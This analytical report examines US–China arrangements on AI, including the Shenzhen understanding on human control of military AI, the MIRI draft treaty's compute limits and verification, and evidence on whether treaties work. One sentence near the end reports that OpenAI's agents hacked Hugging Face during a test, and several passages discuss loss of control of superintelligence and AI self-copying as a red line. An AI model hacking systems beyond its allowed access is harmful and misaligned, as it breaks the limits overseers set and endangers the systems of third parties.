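The public evidence for the Shenzhen understanding on military AI comes from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he spoke more narrowly of "major military actions" and of launching a "major military operation". A promise covering every military decision would rule out a drone that picks its own target, but one covering only the launch of a major operation would allow software to choose every target once a general had ordered the campaign.

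Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, and did not mention military decisions. Xi may have agreed to more in private, or Bessent may have mistaken a general remark for a specific promise. By 28 November neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

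### Why none of these is a treaty

A promise can be legally binding without a signature. In 1933 the ICJ's predecessor held Norway to an oral assurance about Greenland that the Norwegian foreign minister had given a Danish diplomat. In 1974 the ICJ ruled that France's public statements, some of them made to journalists, bound it to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The test is whether a government intended to take on a legal duty, and judges are reluctant to find that it did. Neither Washington nor Beijing has suggested such an intention over AI. A treasury secretary's televised description of an agreement, unconfirmed by the other party, falls well short of showing one.

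The understanding on military decisions is also too unclear to use even as a political promise. Neither government has published an agreed text, so nobody can say which of Bessent's versions applies, and neither has defined "involved". The American commander in the Iran war said that humans would always make the final decision, so the United States could claim that even the software-assisted strikes in that war complied, however briefly officers looked at each target.

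The promise also lacks verification. An automated strike looks the same from outside as one that an officer approved, and neither government has offered to share its records. They have also announced no consequences for a breach. The United States tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips in the same week as the summit, so it seems to have given up nothing in return for the promise and to have nothing to take back if China breaks it.

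### The hotline and the rules for warships

Two Cold War agreements show that a short text with no inspectors, court or penalties can still be useful. Both were more formal than the AI understandings. The United States and the Soviet Union signed them, and the State Department published them among its binding international agreements, though neither went to the Senate.

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Americans needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype line. It proved useful in the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when they exchanged about twenty messages. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used the line to explain why American warplanes were flying towards the ship. Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin,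 used the line to threaten military action if Israel did not stop fighting, and Johnson moved his fleet closer to Syria.

Both governments kept the hotline and paid for better equipment for decades, which suggests that they found it useful, though nobody can prove that it prevented a war.

American and Soviet warships and aircraft shadowed each other so closely that they sometimes collided, as an American destroyer did with Soviet ships on two successive days in May 1967. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required captains to keep well clear, to signal their manoeuvres and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side. Officers from the two navies met privately every year to review complaints.

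American officials put the number of dangerous incidents at more than 100 a year in the late 1960s and about 40 a year by the early 1980s. In October 1973, during another Arab–Israeli war, about 150 American and Soviet ships were in the Mediterranean without a serious clash.

Improving relations in 1972 may also explain part of the decline, and the figures come from a navy that liked the agreement. The agreement could reduce accidents that neither side wanted, but it could not settle a real dispute. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea to contest their right to sail there.

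In the reciprocity model, a state has no reason to cheat if it gains less from cheating than from mutual compliance. A ship's captain, for example, gains little by risking a collision. An AI incident channel should work in much the same way, because neither country wants a crisis over a runaway AI agent. The promise about military decisions is harder to keep, because an army may win a battle by letting software fire without waiting for a human, and its rival would struggle to prove that it had done so.

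### Whether the two sides would use a channel

Chinese officials have not always answered American calls during a crisis. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in April 2001, the American ambassador could not reach senior Chinese officials for hours. In February 2023 China's defence minister refused a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two militaries agreed in September 2026 to sign a memorandum on crisis communication, and describes the Chinese statement as light on details.

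The United States and China adopted non-binding rules for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014. But the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. Such intercepts became much rarer after Biden and Xi met that November. The rules had not changed, so China probably reduced the intercepts because it wanted better relations.

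A closer comparison with AI is the promise Xi and President Obama each made in September 2015 that their governments would not steal trade secrets online to help their companies. The American security company FireEye later found that network break-ins by 72 groups it linked to China had fallen from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten by May 2016. However, the decline began in 2014, soon after the United States had indicted five Chinese officers, and it was threatening sanctions when the presidents met. The promise may have helped for a few years with those threats behind it, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

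An alert is also useful only if the other side believes it. Suppose China detects a serious intrusion from an American company's servers, and thinks from experience that 20 per cent of such intrusions are accidents and 80 per cent are spying. If Washington sends an alert for 90 per cent of accidents and falsely describes 10 per cent of spying operations as accidents, China should put the chance that the intrusion was an accident at about 69 per cent if it receives an alert and under 3 per cent if it does not. If Washington lied about half of its spying operations, the chance after an alert would be only 31 per cent.

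These figures hold only if the American government knows about the accident. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took 54 days to discover the breach. A government channel would have been useless during that time, and would have helped afterwards only if the company had told the government promptly.

### The United Nations and China's own organisation

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. A scientific panel of 40 experts writes yearly reports, and a Global Dialogue brings governments together to discuss AI. The Dialogue's first sessions are scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can make binding rules, and neither covers military AI.

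The United States objected even to this, and only Paraguay joined it in voting against the panel's members when the Assembly appointed them in February 2026, by 117 votes to 2. Two years earlier, the United States had led the Assembly's first resolution on AI, with China among the co-sponsors. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, supported the new dialogue with China but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported.

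China says that the UN should be the main channel, a position its foreign ministry repeated at a briefing in September 2026 (Sputnik's Chinese service). It has also been building its own organisation. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai, and a reporter at the September briefing referred to such a body as recently founded. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly developing ones, at a conference in Shanghai that July.

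China presents the organisation as a way for poorer countries to share in AI. It could give China influence over technical standards and give poorer countries a say that they lack in talks between the American and Chinese presidents. It is unlikely to restrain the United States or China, because the United States has no reason to accept its decisions and the other members would depend on China for technology.

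### Declarations on military AI

Governments have also adopted several voluntary declarations on the military use of AI, most of them at the REAIM summits, which the Netherlands and South Korea started.

| Declaration | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Yes | Yes | No |
| American-led Political Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | No | No |
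| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | Yes | No | No |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | No | No | No |

The documents China rejected were more specific than the Hague text it accepted, which called for responsible use in general terms. For example, the Political Declaration, which more than 50 countries have endorsed, calls for legal reviews, testing and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

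An early American draft of the Political Declaration would also have kept humans involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons. That would have covered early-warning software, which the Lima pledge leaves out. The United States dropped the sentence from the final version, but the Seoul blueprint, which China declined to endorse, included a similar one. At A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States was no longer among them.

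### A step towards law or a substitute for it

Supporters of voluntary commitments can point to several that later became law. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was not binding when it was adopted in 1948, but in 1966 the Covenant turned much of it into treaty duties. States can adopt a voluntary commitment quickly, see whether it works, and then put the practice they have become used to into a treaty.

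Nuclear accidents provide the best precedent for an AI incident channel. In 1985 the IAEA published voluntary guidelines on warning other countries about radioactive releases. The Soviet Union gave no warning after the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986, and the world first learned of it two days later, when a Swedish power station detected the fallout. That September, governments adopted a binding convention on early notification based on the guidelines. It specifies which accidents a state must report and what information it must give, and all three great powers have joined. AI negotiators could copy that structure, although other countries may find a runaway AI agent harder to detect than fallout.

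Sceptics reply that governments often make non-binding promises in order to avoid a treaty. The United States proposed a voluntary document in Geneva as an alternative to a binding protocol, and it can now cite Shenzhen to show that it takes human control seriously. More than 140 countries have joined a voluntary code on ballistic missiles since 2002, but no treaty has followed. Promises also depend on the people who made them, as the 2024 Geneva dialogue did.

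The nuclear pledge has not become customary international law either. Four of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states have promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but they presented this as policy rather than a legal duty, and Russia has not joined them.

The sceptics have the better case on military AI, where the United States opposes a treaty and both governments have backed away from the more detailed declarations. The two governments' interests are closer on AI incidents, and a shock like Chernobyl could persuade them to accept a duty to notify. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A signed text that defined an incident and named the officials who must report it would be a modest start, but it would not require either country to open its laboratories or military bases to inspectors.

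## Proposed treaties to limit advanced AI

Several groups outside government have proposed treaties that would open American and Chinese AI laboratories and data centres to inspectors. No great power has endorsed any of these proposals. The most detailed one sets numerical limits, deadlines and penalties, so readers can work out what it would restrict and how much of it inspectors could check.

### Red lines and a nuclear-style agency

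Campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN in September 2025. More than 200 prominent people asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. The organisers offered examples, such as AI launching nuclear weapons or copying itself without authorisation, but left the choice to governments. A month later, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far better than humans at all mental tasks) until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Both texts are very short, and neither sets up inspections.

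So far, governments have only issued declarations on limiting advanced AI. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) reports that 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared in September 2026 that AI must stay under human control. The next day, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Governments have not agreed on any red lines, and the campaign's deadline is less than a month away.

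Other proposals are modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need a similar agency for superintelligence, with the power to inspect systems, require audits and restrict their use. But the IAEA mainly inspects countries that have agreed not to have nuclear weapons. An AI agency built the same way would inspect almost every country except the United States and China. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an agency instead certify each country's regulation of AI, and that members restrict trade with countries that failed. This could put pressure on a small state, but much less on the United States and China, because other countries want to buy their products.

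Guerreschi leads a coalition of ten groups that wants a "Baruch Plan for AI". The original plan, which the United States presented in 1946, would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority whose penalties no state could veto. The Soviet Union, which did not yet have a bomb, refused to accept controls while the United States still had bombs. A country that is behind in AI could make the same objection.

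### The MIRI draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, believes that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. In November 2025, its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a full treaty text with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the treaty's fifteen articles and notes that the first borrows its form from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A related version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns that its writers are "not well-versed in international law".

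The limits rest on compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that it takes to train a model. The main rules are:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, or use more than 10²³ to train an existing one further.
- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored facility.
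- Members may not do research that would make powerful AI much cheaper to train or easier to hide.
- Members may not normally sell AI chips or the machines that make them to non-members.

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models above the ceiling by mid-2025. By comparison, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk only above 10²⁵ operations. Under the draft, people could keep using existing models, but companies could not train better general-purpose ones, possibly for decades.

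Under MIRI's draft treaty, a council that initially consists of the United States and China would make decisions by consensus. The draft allows challenge inspections of suspicious sites within 24 hours, up to 20 a year in each country, but the council must approve each one, so either country could veto an inspection on its own territory. The clause is modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless that convention's council votes to stop it. The MIRI council would also have to agree unanimously that a member had broken the treaty, so neither the United States nor China could be found in breach without its own vote.

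The other council member could still act alone. Article XII lets any party take "Protective Actions" on credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, even in a country that has not joined. These actions include sabotage by hacking, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. The acting state must explain itself publicly, spare civilians where practical and stop once the threat ends. Scher and colleagues argue that nations will defend themselves anyway, and that an explicit clause deters cheating and limits abuse.

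A treaty clause that allows military strikes to stop AI training conflicts with existing law. The UN Charter's right of self-defence requires an armed attack, and training a model is not one on any ordinary reading. The Charter also overrides other treaties, and two countries cannot sign away the rights of a third. Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent, but many lawyers consider those strikes unlawful. A strike by the United States or China on the other's data centres would also risk nuclear war, so the threat may not be credible between the two countries that matter most.

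Russia gets no seat on the council at first. If it joined, the United States and China could amend the treaty without its consent. A member may leave on twelve months' notice, but it must first hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chip-making equipment. A government leaving to build advanced AI would have strong reason to refuse.

### How long a banned training run takes

The time needed for a training run is the total number of operations divided by the number that the chips complete each second. An H100 chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, but it spends part of its time waiting for data. At 40 per cent use, it completes about 4 × 10¹⁴ a second.

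Ten thousand such chips deliver 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so they need 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days, to perform 10²⁴ operations. Sixteen chips deliver 6.4 × 10¹⁵ a second and need about 156 million seconds, or five years. Scher and colleagues get two years for 16 chips because they assume 50 per cent utilisation and less precise arithmetic, which an H100 does about twice as fast.

The table sets these times beside their estimates of how easily governments could find data centres of each size.

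| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Chance of finding the site |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 29 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 9.5 months | Difficult below this size |
| 16 | 5 years | No monitoring required |

Sites with around 1,000 chips are difficult to police because they could exceed the treaty's ceiling in a month and intelligence agencies might not notice. A government that openly abandoned the treaty could use its large sites to exceed the ceiling within hours, too quickly for sanctions to work. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying the world's AI chips would give other countries much longer to respond, but they prefer to keep the chips running so that people can keep using existing AI.

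### Why a fixed threshold wears out

Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number needed falls by a factor of three each year. After three years it would have fallen by a factor of 27, so a model that once took 10²⁴ operations would take about 3.7 × 10²². Sixteen chips could then train it in 67 days instead of five years. To give the same protection, the limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall from 16 to less than one.

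Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven. The MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body tighten the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Either great power could therefore keep an outdated limit in place.

This is why the draft restricts research as well as chips. It would forbid people from publishing, funding or teaching prohibited methods. To check compliance, officials would interview AI researchers, track their employment and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to monitor. The ban would restrict free expression, so it would have to meet the Covenant's tests of legality and necessity. A ban on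 "research that materially advances toward superintelligence" is probably too vague for scientists to know what is illegal. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone creates it. The government dropped its best-known case under that law, against *The Progressive* magazine in 1979, before the Supreme Court could rule on whether such secrecy is constitutional.

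A limit on training also misses improvements that come later. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a finished model can gain abilities by using more computation on each answer. Scher and colleagues relied on an August 2025 judgement that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much by themselves. They wrote that if models can do so, a treaty must also control what people run on the chips, which is harder to monitor. By July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked the American government to prepare to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. A new draft would probably have to include controls on chip use from the start.

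### Four stages of verification

Inspectors would start at the chip factories. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, one Dutch company makes the machines that print them, and two or three firms supply most of the special memory they need. Inspectors could count the parts, record each chip's serial number and trace the chip to its buyer. Manufacturers keep sales records and the United States controls exports, but no international body collects the records. China has its own growing chip industry. Taiwan is not a member of the UN, so it would need a special arrangement, like the one under which it accepts IAEA inspections.

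Each country would then register its large data centres. Under the MIRI draft, governments would have 120 days to list the location, number and connections of their chips, with an update every 90 days and two weeks' notice before anyone moves them. Chips sold before the treaty would be hard to account for. If the world had 5 million advanced chips and the register missed 1 per cent, the missing 50,000 could together perform 10²⁴ operations in about 14 hours. Those chips could be enough for a banned project, though their owners would have to bring them together without anyone noticing.

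Under proposed treaties to limit advanced AI, inspectors would visit data centres and check the chips there against a register. The IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear plants, and similar equipment could show whether anyone had removed a chip or opened a server. But governments have not given foreign inspectors a right to enter AI data centres.

The last stage is to check what the chips are computing. Training usually requires much faster connections between chips than answering users' questions does, so inspectors could limit the speed of those connections. They could also measure power and network traffic, or ask the operator for a log of its work and rerun random parts of it on a computer they trust. If 1 per cent of the logged work were false, rerunning 300 random samples would expose at least one false entry about 95 per cent of the time. Rerunning samples would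 not reveal work on chips outside the register.

Engineers also hope to build chips that report or restrict their own use. A 2024 estimate, which Scher and colleagues still considered relevant a year later, was that versions that could resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop.

| Stage | Available now | Missing or still research |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production | Company sales records, export controls | A shared international record |
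| Register of data centres | Satellites and power data for large sites | Small sites, chips already sold |
| Inspections | Cameras, seals, experience from nuclear plants | A legal right of entry |
| Checking the computation | Power and network measurements | Reliable reruns, secure chips, privacy from a rival state |

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, object that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that independent experts can check, while nobody has an equivalent test for whether an AI system will cause harm. This objection is strongest against a treaty that limits what AI can do. A limit on compute avoids part of the problem because chips and electricity are physical, but only while compute remains a good guide to an AI system's ability. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that governments might begin by exchanging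 information instead of setting limits. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, reports that verification research is under way but wants many more teams to work on it.

### What a rival could learn

Verification can also expose secrets, and this transparency–security trade-off may be harder to solve than the engineering problems. To prove that a training run stayed below a limit, an inspector may need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. Daley explains that a rival could use this information to infer how quickly the inspected country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites serve its armed forces or spies. Even a monthly total could reveal when a company is preparing a new model. The rival could also store the data and learn more from it later with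 better AI.

The MIRI draft's disclosure rules carry a considerable risk. Before an approved training run, a company must show the technical body all of its code and data. It must also hand over copies of the model on request. The technical body then passes everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. This would help each government verify compliance for itself, but it would also give each a good view of the other's methods. The draft allows lighter inspections at sensitive sites such as military data centres, but a government that wanted to cheat would probably do so at one of those sites.

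Daley proposes the reverse, a system that reveals only whether a site complied, which in Coe and Vaynman's model would always make a deal possible. The inspected country could also check what information the system released. One cryptographic method is a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces someone a statement is true without revealing anything else. A chip could in principle use one to prove that a run used fewer than 10²⁴ operations without disclosing the model. Daley reports that researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this works for a whole treaty against a hostile government.

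He also expects improvements to cause new arguments. A state that fears spying gives inspectors less data, which leaves more doubt about compliance, and opponents at home use that doubt to demand closer inspections. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. They settled for a treaty that did not cover underground tests, the kind that required inspectors. A similar compromise on AI might cover only sites visible from space.

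### Whether a deal is rational

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual case for the United States racing to superintelligence defeats itself, because it assumes the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. If so, China and Russia have a strong reason to attack the American project before it succeeds. A system powerful enough to defeat a nuclear-armed state would also be a mortal danger to its makers if they lost control of it, and whoever controlled it could escape the checks of American democracy. They conclude that rational governments should prefer mutual restraint, and should race only if they expect the other side to.

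Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. The risk of losing control can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. For example, suppose two countries face a single decision with the payoffs from the repeated game in the first section, plus a payoff of 0 for a state that holds back while its rival races. Suppose also that any race carries a 30 per cent chance that someone loses control, an outcome worth −5 to each country.

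| Outcome for one country | No risk of losing control | 30 per cent risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 5 | 2 |
| Both race | 1 | −0.8 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | −1.5 |

With no risk of losing control of AI, racing is always better. With a 30 per cent risk, a country does better by holding back if it thinks its rival is at least 41 per cent likely to do the same. Verification matters here because it raises that confidence. At a 10 per cent risk, however, racing alone would still be worth 4, more than mutual restraint, although a government that counted the disaster as −20 would prefer restraint. The argument therefore depends on how likely and how terrible leaders think a loss of control would be, and many do not share MIRI's fears.

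Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject any treaty to limit advanced AI. Their article comes from the National Institute for Public Policy, a defence think tank in Virginia, and they note that an AI model largely wrote its middle section. They argue that China would join a treaty in order to cheat, and that American courts would make American companies obey it while the Communist Party protected Chinese ones. They add that China is behind in the best models and chips, so a general slowdown would help it catch up. They consider verification almost impossible because the same model can draft a legal brief and a cyberattack, with nothing visible for an inspector to count. They want the United States instead to deny China chips, tools and cloud services, and to develop its own AI as fast as it can.

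The history of arms control gives Dodge and Hochberg some support. The Soviet Union cheated on the biological weapons ban for about two decades, and China ignored the South China Sea arbitration award. But supporters of a treaty propose to count chips and monitor their use rather than trust China, and this does not require anyone to judge whether a particular answer is harmful. Dodge and Hochberg's policy needs much of the same monitoring. They want to control chips "already in the wild" and access through the cloud, yet they describe computing time as impossible to inspect. They also document serious gaps in existing export controls, citing a Singapore case over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. If officials can't track chips well enough for a treaty, they will struggle to keep them from China.

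Denial may also be temporary. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that American control over key technologies will last five to ten years. After that, China could have its own advanced chips and less reason to accept monitoring. Their best reply is that a lead of several years could decide the contest. Anthropic makes a milder version of this argument in an essay about 2028, writing that democracies must lead in AI and currently have a substantial advantage in compute. In September, however, its chief executive called for developers to slow the improvement of AI so that safety work could keep up (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The two positions are compatible if a lead gives the United States time to be careful, but if the United States plans to stay ahead, it has little to offer China.

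Daley identifies the hardest case for a treaty, in which advanced AI would give the winner lasting dominance. The leading country would then gain from secrecy and refuse monitoring. The United States and the Soviet Union, by contrast, accepted nuclear limits partly because neither could escape the other's missiles. Katzke and Futerman would reply that AI could bring such dominance only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when its makers would be most likely to lose control. That is a good answer to a government that takes the danger seriously, but one confident in its engineers can believe it would win and dismiss the risk of losing control.

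Katzke and Futerman are less convincing on verification. They claim that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. But companies now develop their most advanced models to sell them, and the same data centres may serve businesses, spies and soldiers, so inspectors would have to enter sites that are important for many other reasons.

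Evidence about the risk could change governments' calculations. According to Aguirre, a UN-backed scientific panel warned in September 2026 that safeguards were "unravelling", after OpenAI's agents hacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face during a test. But neither Trump nor Xi has so far proposed a ceiling on training.

Daley describes a smaller bargain that requires less trust. The United States and China would declare any training run above a set size and let the other side monitor it, without having to stop it. This suits rivals who expect to stay close in AI capability and want to avoid surprises. It would give both governments experience with inspections and some warning of what the other was building, but it would not achieve MIRI's aim of preventing superintelligence.

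### Laws a treaty could build on

A treaty on compute would need domestic agencies and laws, because private companies own most of the chips. At a June 2025 hearing, a sponsor of the Chip Security Act said it would require advanced AI chips to verify their location and companies to report diverted ones (U.S. Congress, 2025). The bill is meant to keep chips out of China, but location verification could also help maintain an international register. Chip tracking has already raised the transparency–security trade-off. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote shutdown functions in chips made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had such functions. China is unlikely to accept a tracking system that only Americans control.

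The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to submit models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations for government testing before release. It would give the United States an agency that could measure training runs, though its threshold is a hundred times MIRI's ceiling. Other bills go further, and *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that lawmakers in the United States and Britain wanted to prohibit superintelligence.

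China already makes companies register many public AI services and assess their security, under rules in force since August 2023. In September 2025, Chinese standards officials published a framework that added preventing a loss of human control to its principles. A revised cybersecurity law, in effect since January 2026, calls for better monitoring of AI risks. The 2023 rules give the government detailed knowledge of its companies, but they do not cap compute, and they exempt models that developers have not offered to the public. A treaty would have to cover those models too, because the most dangerous training run might produce a model that is never released.

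The Institute for Progress recommends that American officials use the existing dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI ability and to prepare verification measures. The two governments could test a sealed monitoring device at one data centre in each country without agreeing on any limit. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar with nuclear weapons in 1988, when their scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites. Two years later, they ratified a treaty they had signed in 1974 to limit underground tests.

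## What statistical studies say about whether treaties work

Supporters of an AI treaty usually cite a few well-known precedents, such as the 1987 treaty under which Washington and Moscow destroyed missiles. Researchers have also studied many treaties at once, comparing countries that joined with countries that did not, or the same countries before and after joining. Their results are discouraging for most treaties outside trade and finance, but few of the studies concern weapons, and the great powers are a tiny part of the data.

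### The largest review

Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published the broadest of these studies in 2022. It includes a meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier studies to estimate an average effect. Hoffman wrote for Democracy Without Borders that the team went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects in numbers. Poirier told Nautilus (*Do International Treaties Work?*) that only 82 of these gave enough detail to combine, and the team analysed 53 treaties.

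Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* compares studies of very different outcomes, from trade flows to torture, by converting their results to Z-statistics. A Z-statistic is normally an estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. A treaty estimated to raise trade by 6 per cent, with a standard error of 2 percentage points, has a Z of 3, while one estimated to cut pollution by 4 per cent, with a standard error of 4 points, has a Z of 1. Researchers usually treat a value above about 2 as unlikely to be due to chance. But Z reflects the strength of the evidence as well as the size of the effect, so a study with a great deal of data can produce a high Z for a trivial benefit.

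The team then calculated a 95 per cent confidence interval for each policy area, which is roughly the range of average effects that fit the data. Only the interval for trade and finance was entirely above zero. The table combines that result with the number of treaties with enforcement mechanisms, which CTV News reported.

| Policy area | Clear effect in the intended direction? | Treaties with enforcement mechanisms |
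|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | Yes | 9 of 20 |
| Environment | No | 2 of 5 |
| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | No, in any of the four | 0 of 28 |

An interval that includes zero does not prove that a treaty failed, since an interval from −0.4 to 1.2, for example, would be consistent with slight harm, no effect or a considerable benefit. Poirier and Hoffman accept that many treaties either have not worked or have not been studied rigorously enough. This caution applies especially to security treaties, because the group of 28 combines them with treaties on three other subjects.

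Some treaties appeared to do harm. The Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, with studies linking it to more child labour and worse human rights practices. But every UN member except the United States has joined it, so researchers have almost no non-members for comparison. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* also describes contradictory studies of the Convention against Torture. One found that countries were less likely to torture a year after signing, while another found that joining made torture more likely.

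The result for trade and finance is more robust. Drabek and Iwasaki combined 1,099 estimates from 41 studies and found that investment and trade treaties increased foreign investment. But more trade or investment doesn't necessarily mean compliance, since two countries can trade more after signing an agreement even if both break some of its rules. Studies of human rights treaties, by contrast, usually measure the conduct that the treaties forbid.

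### What the enforcement result rests on

Hoffman and his colleagues examined four optional treaty features: information sharing, monitoring by an oversight body, a complaints procedure, and enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement appeared to help. The team had planned this comparison in its published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, rather than choosing it after seeing the results.

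The evidence that enforcement makes treaties work better is thin, because only two of the 33 treaties outside trade and finance had enforcement mechanisms, and both were environmental. Something else about those two could explain why they did better. None of the security treaties had an enforcement mechanism, so the study cannot show whether penalties would make an arms treaty work.

Trade treaties worked with or without enforcement clauses, according to Poirier. One likely reason is that a government can often retaliate against a trading partner even if the treaty doesn't provide for it. Exporters also lose money when a deal collapses, so they press their governments to keep it. Companies could likewise press governments to keep an AI treaty if they needed it to buy chips or sell abroad.

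The review found no benefit from oversight, but this is weak evidence against inspecting AI data centres. Oversight under human rights treaties usually means a committee reading governments' reports, which has little in common with an officer counting warheads at a missile base. The review also covered only treaties with more than two parties, which excludes the INF Treaty and New START and would exclude an AI treaty between the United States and China.

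Treaties negotiated in small groups appeared to work better, perhaps because negotiators in large conferences weaken a text until everyone can accept it. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons fit that explanation, but the objections came from powerful states, which would also have to join a smaller treaty for it to be worthwhile.

Studies also found larger effects when they measured from signature rather than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that the negotiations, with their publicity and contact between officials, may influence governments more than the legal duty does. *Before Ratification* offers a different explanation: a government may change its policies early to persuade another country to ratify. In that case the treaty caused the change, but a study that measures from ratification misses it.

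### States that would have behaved well anyway

The main difficulty for all these studies is that governments choose which treaties to join. Suppose 100 countries could join a ban on autonomous weapons. Sixty face no serious threat, and 10 per cent of them would use such weapons with or without a ban. The other 40 have dangerous neighbours, and 60 per cent of them would use the weapons. Fifty of the safe countries join, but only ten of the threatened ones do.

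Now suppose the ban has no effect. Five of the safe members and six of the threatened members use the weapons, which is 11 of 60, or 18 per cent. Outside the ban, one safe country and 18 threatened ones use them, which is 19 of 40, or 48 per cent. Comparing the two rates would make it look as if the ban had cut use by 29 percentage points.

Selection can also hide a real benefit. If repressive governments join a human rights treaty to improve their image, its members will tend to have poor human rights records even if the treaty restrains some of them a little.

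Researchers can correct for this in several ways. They can compare only countries that face similar threats, which in the example makes the false effect disappear. Matching applies the same idea to many characteristics at once by pairing each member with a non-member that resembles it. Another method, difference-in-differences, compares how the two groups change over time. If violations fall from 40 to 30 among members and from 40 to 36 among similar non-members, the treaty's estimated effect is six fewer violations, the difference between the two declines. The method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the treaty.

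None of these methods fully accounts for factors researchers can't observe, such as a leader's intentions. A reforming government may sign a treaty and release political prisoners in the same month because it had already decided to do both. Researchers use selection models to try to estimate such hidden differences from the decision to join, but the results depend heavily on assumptions about that decision.

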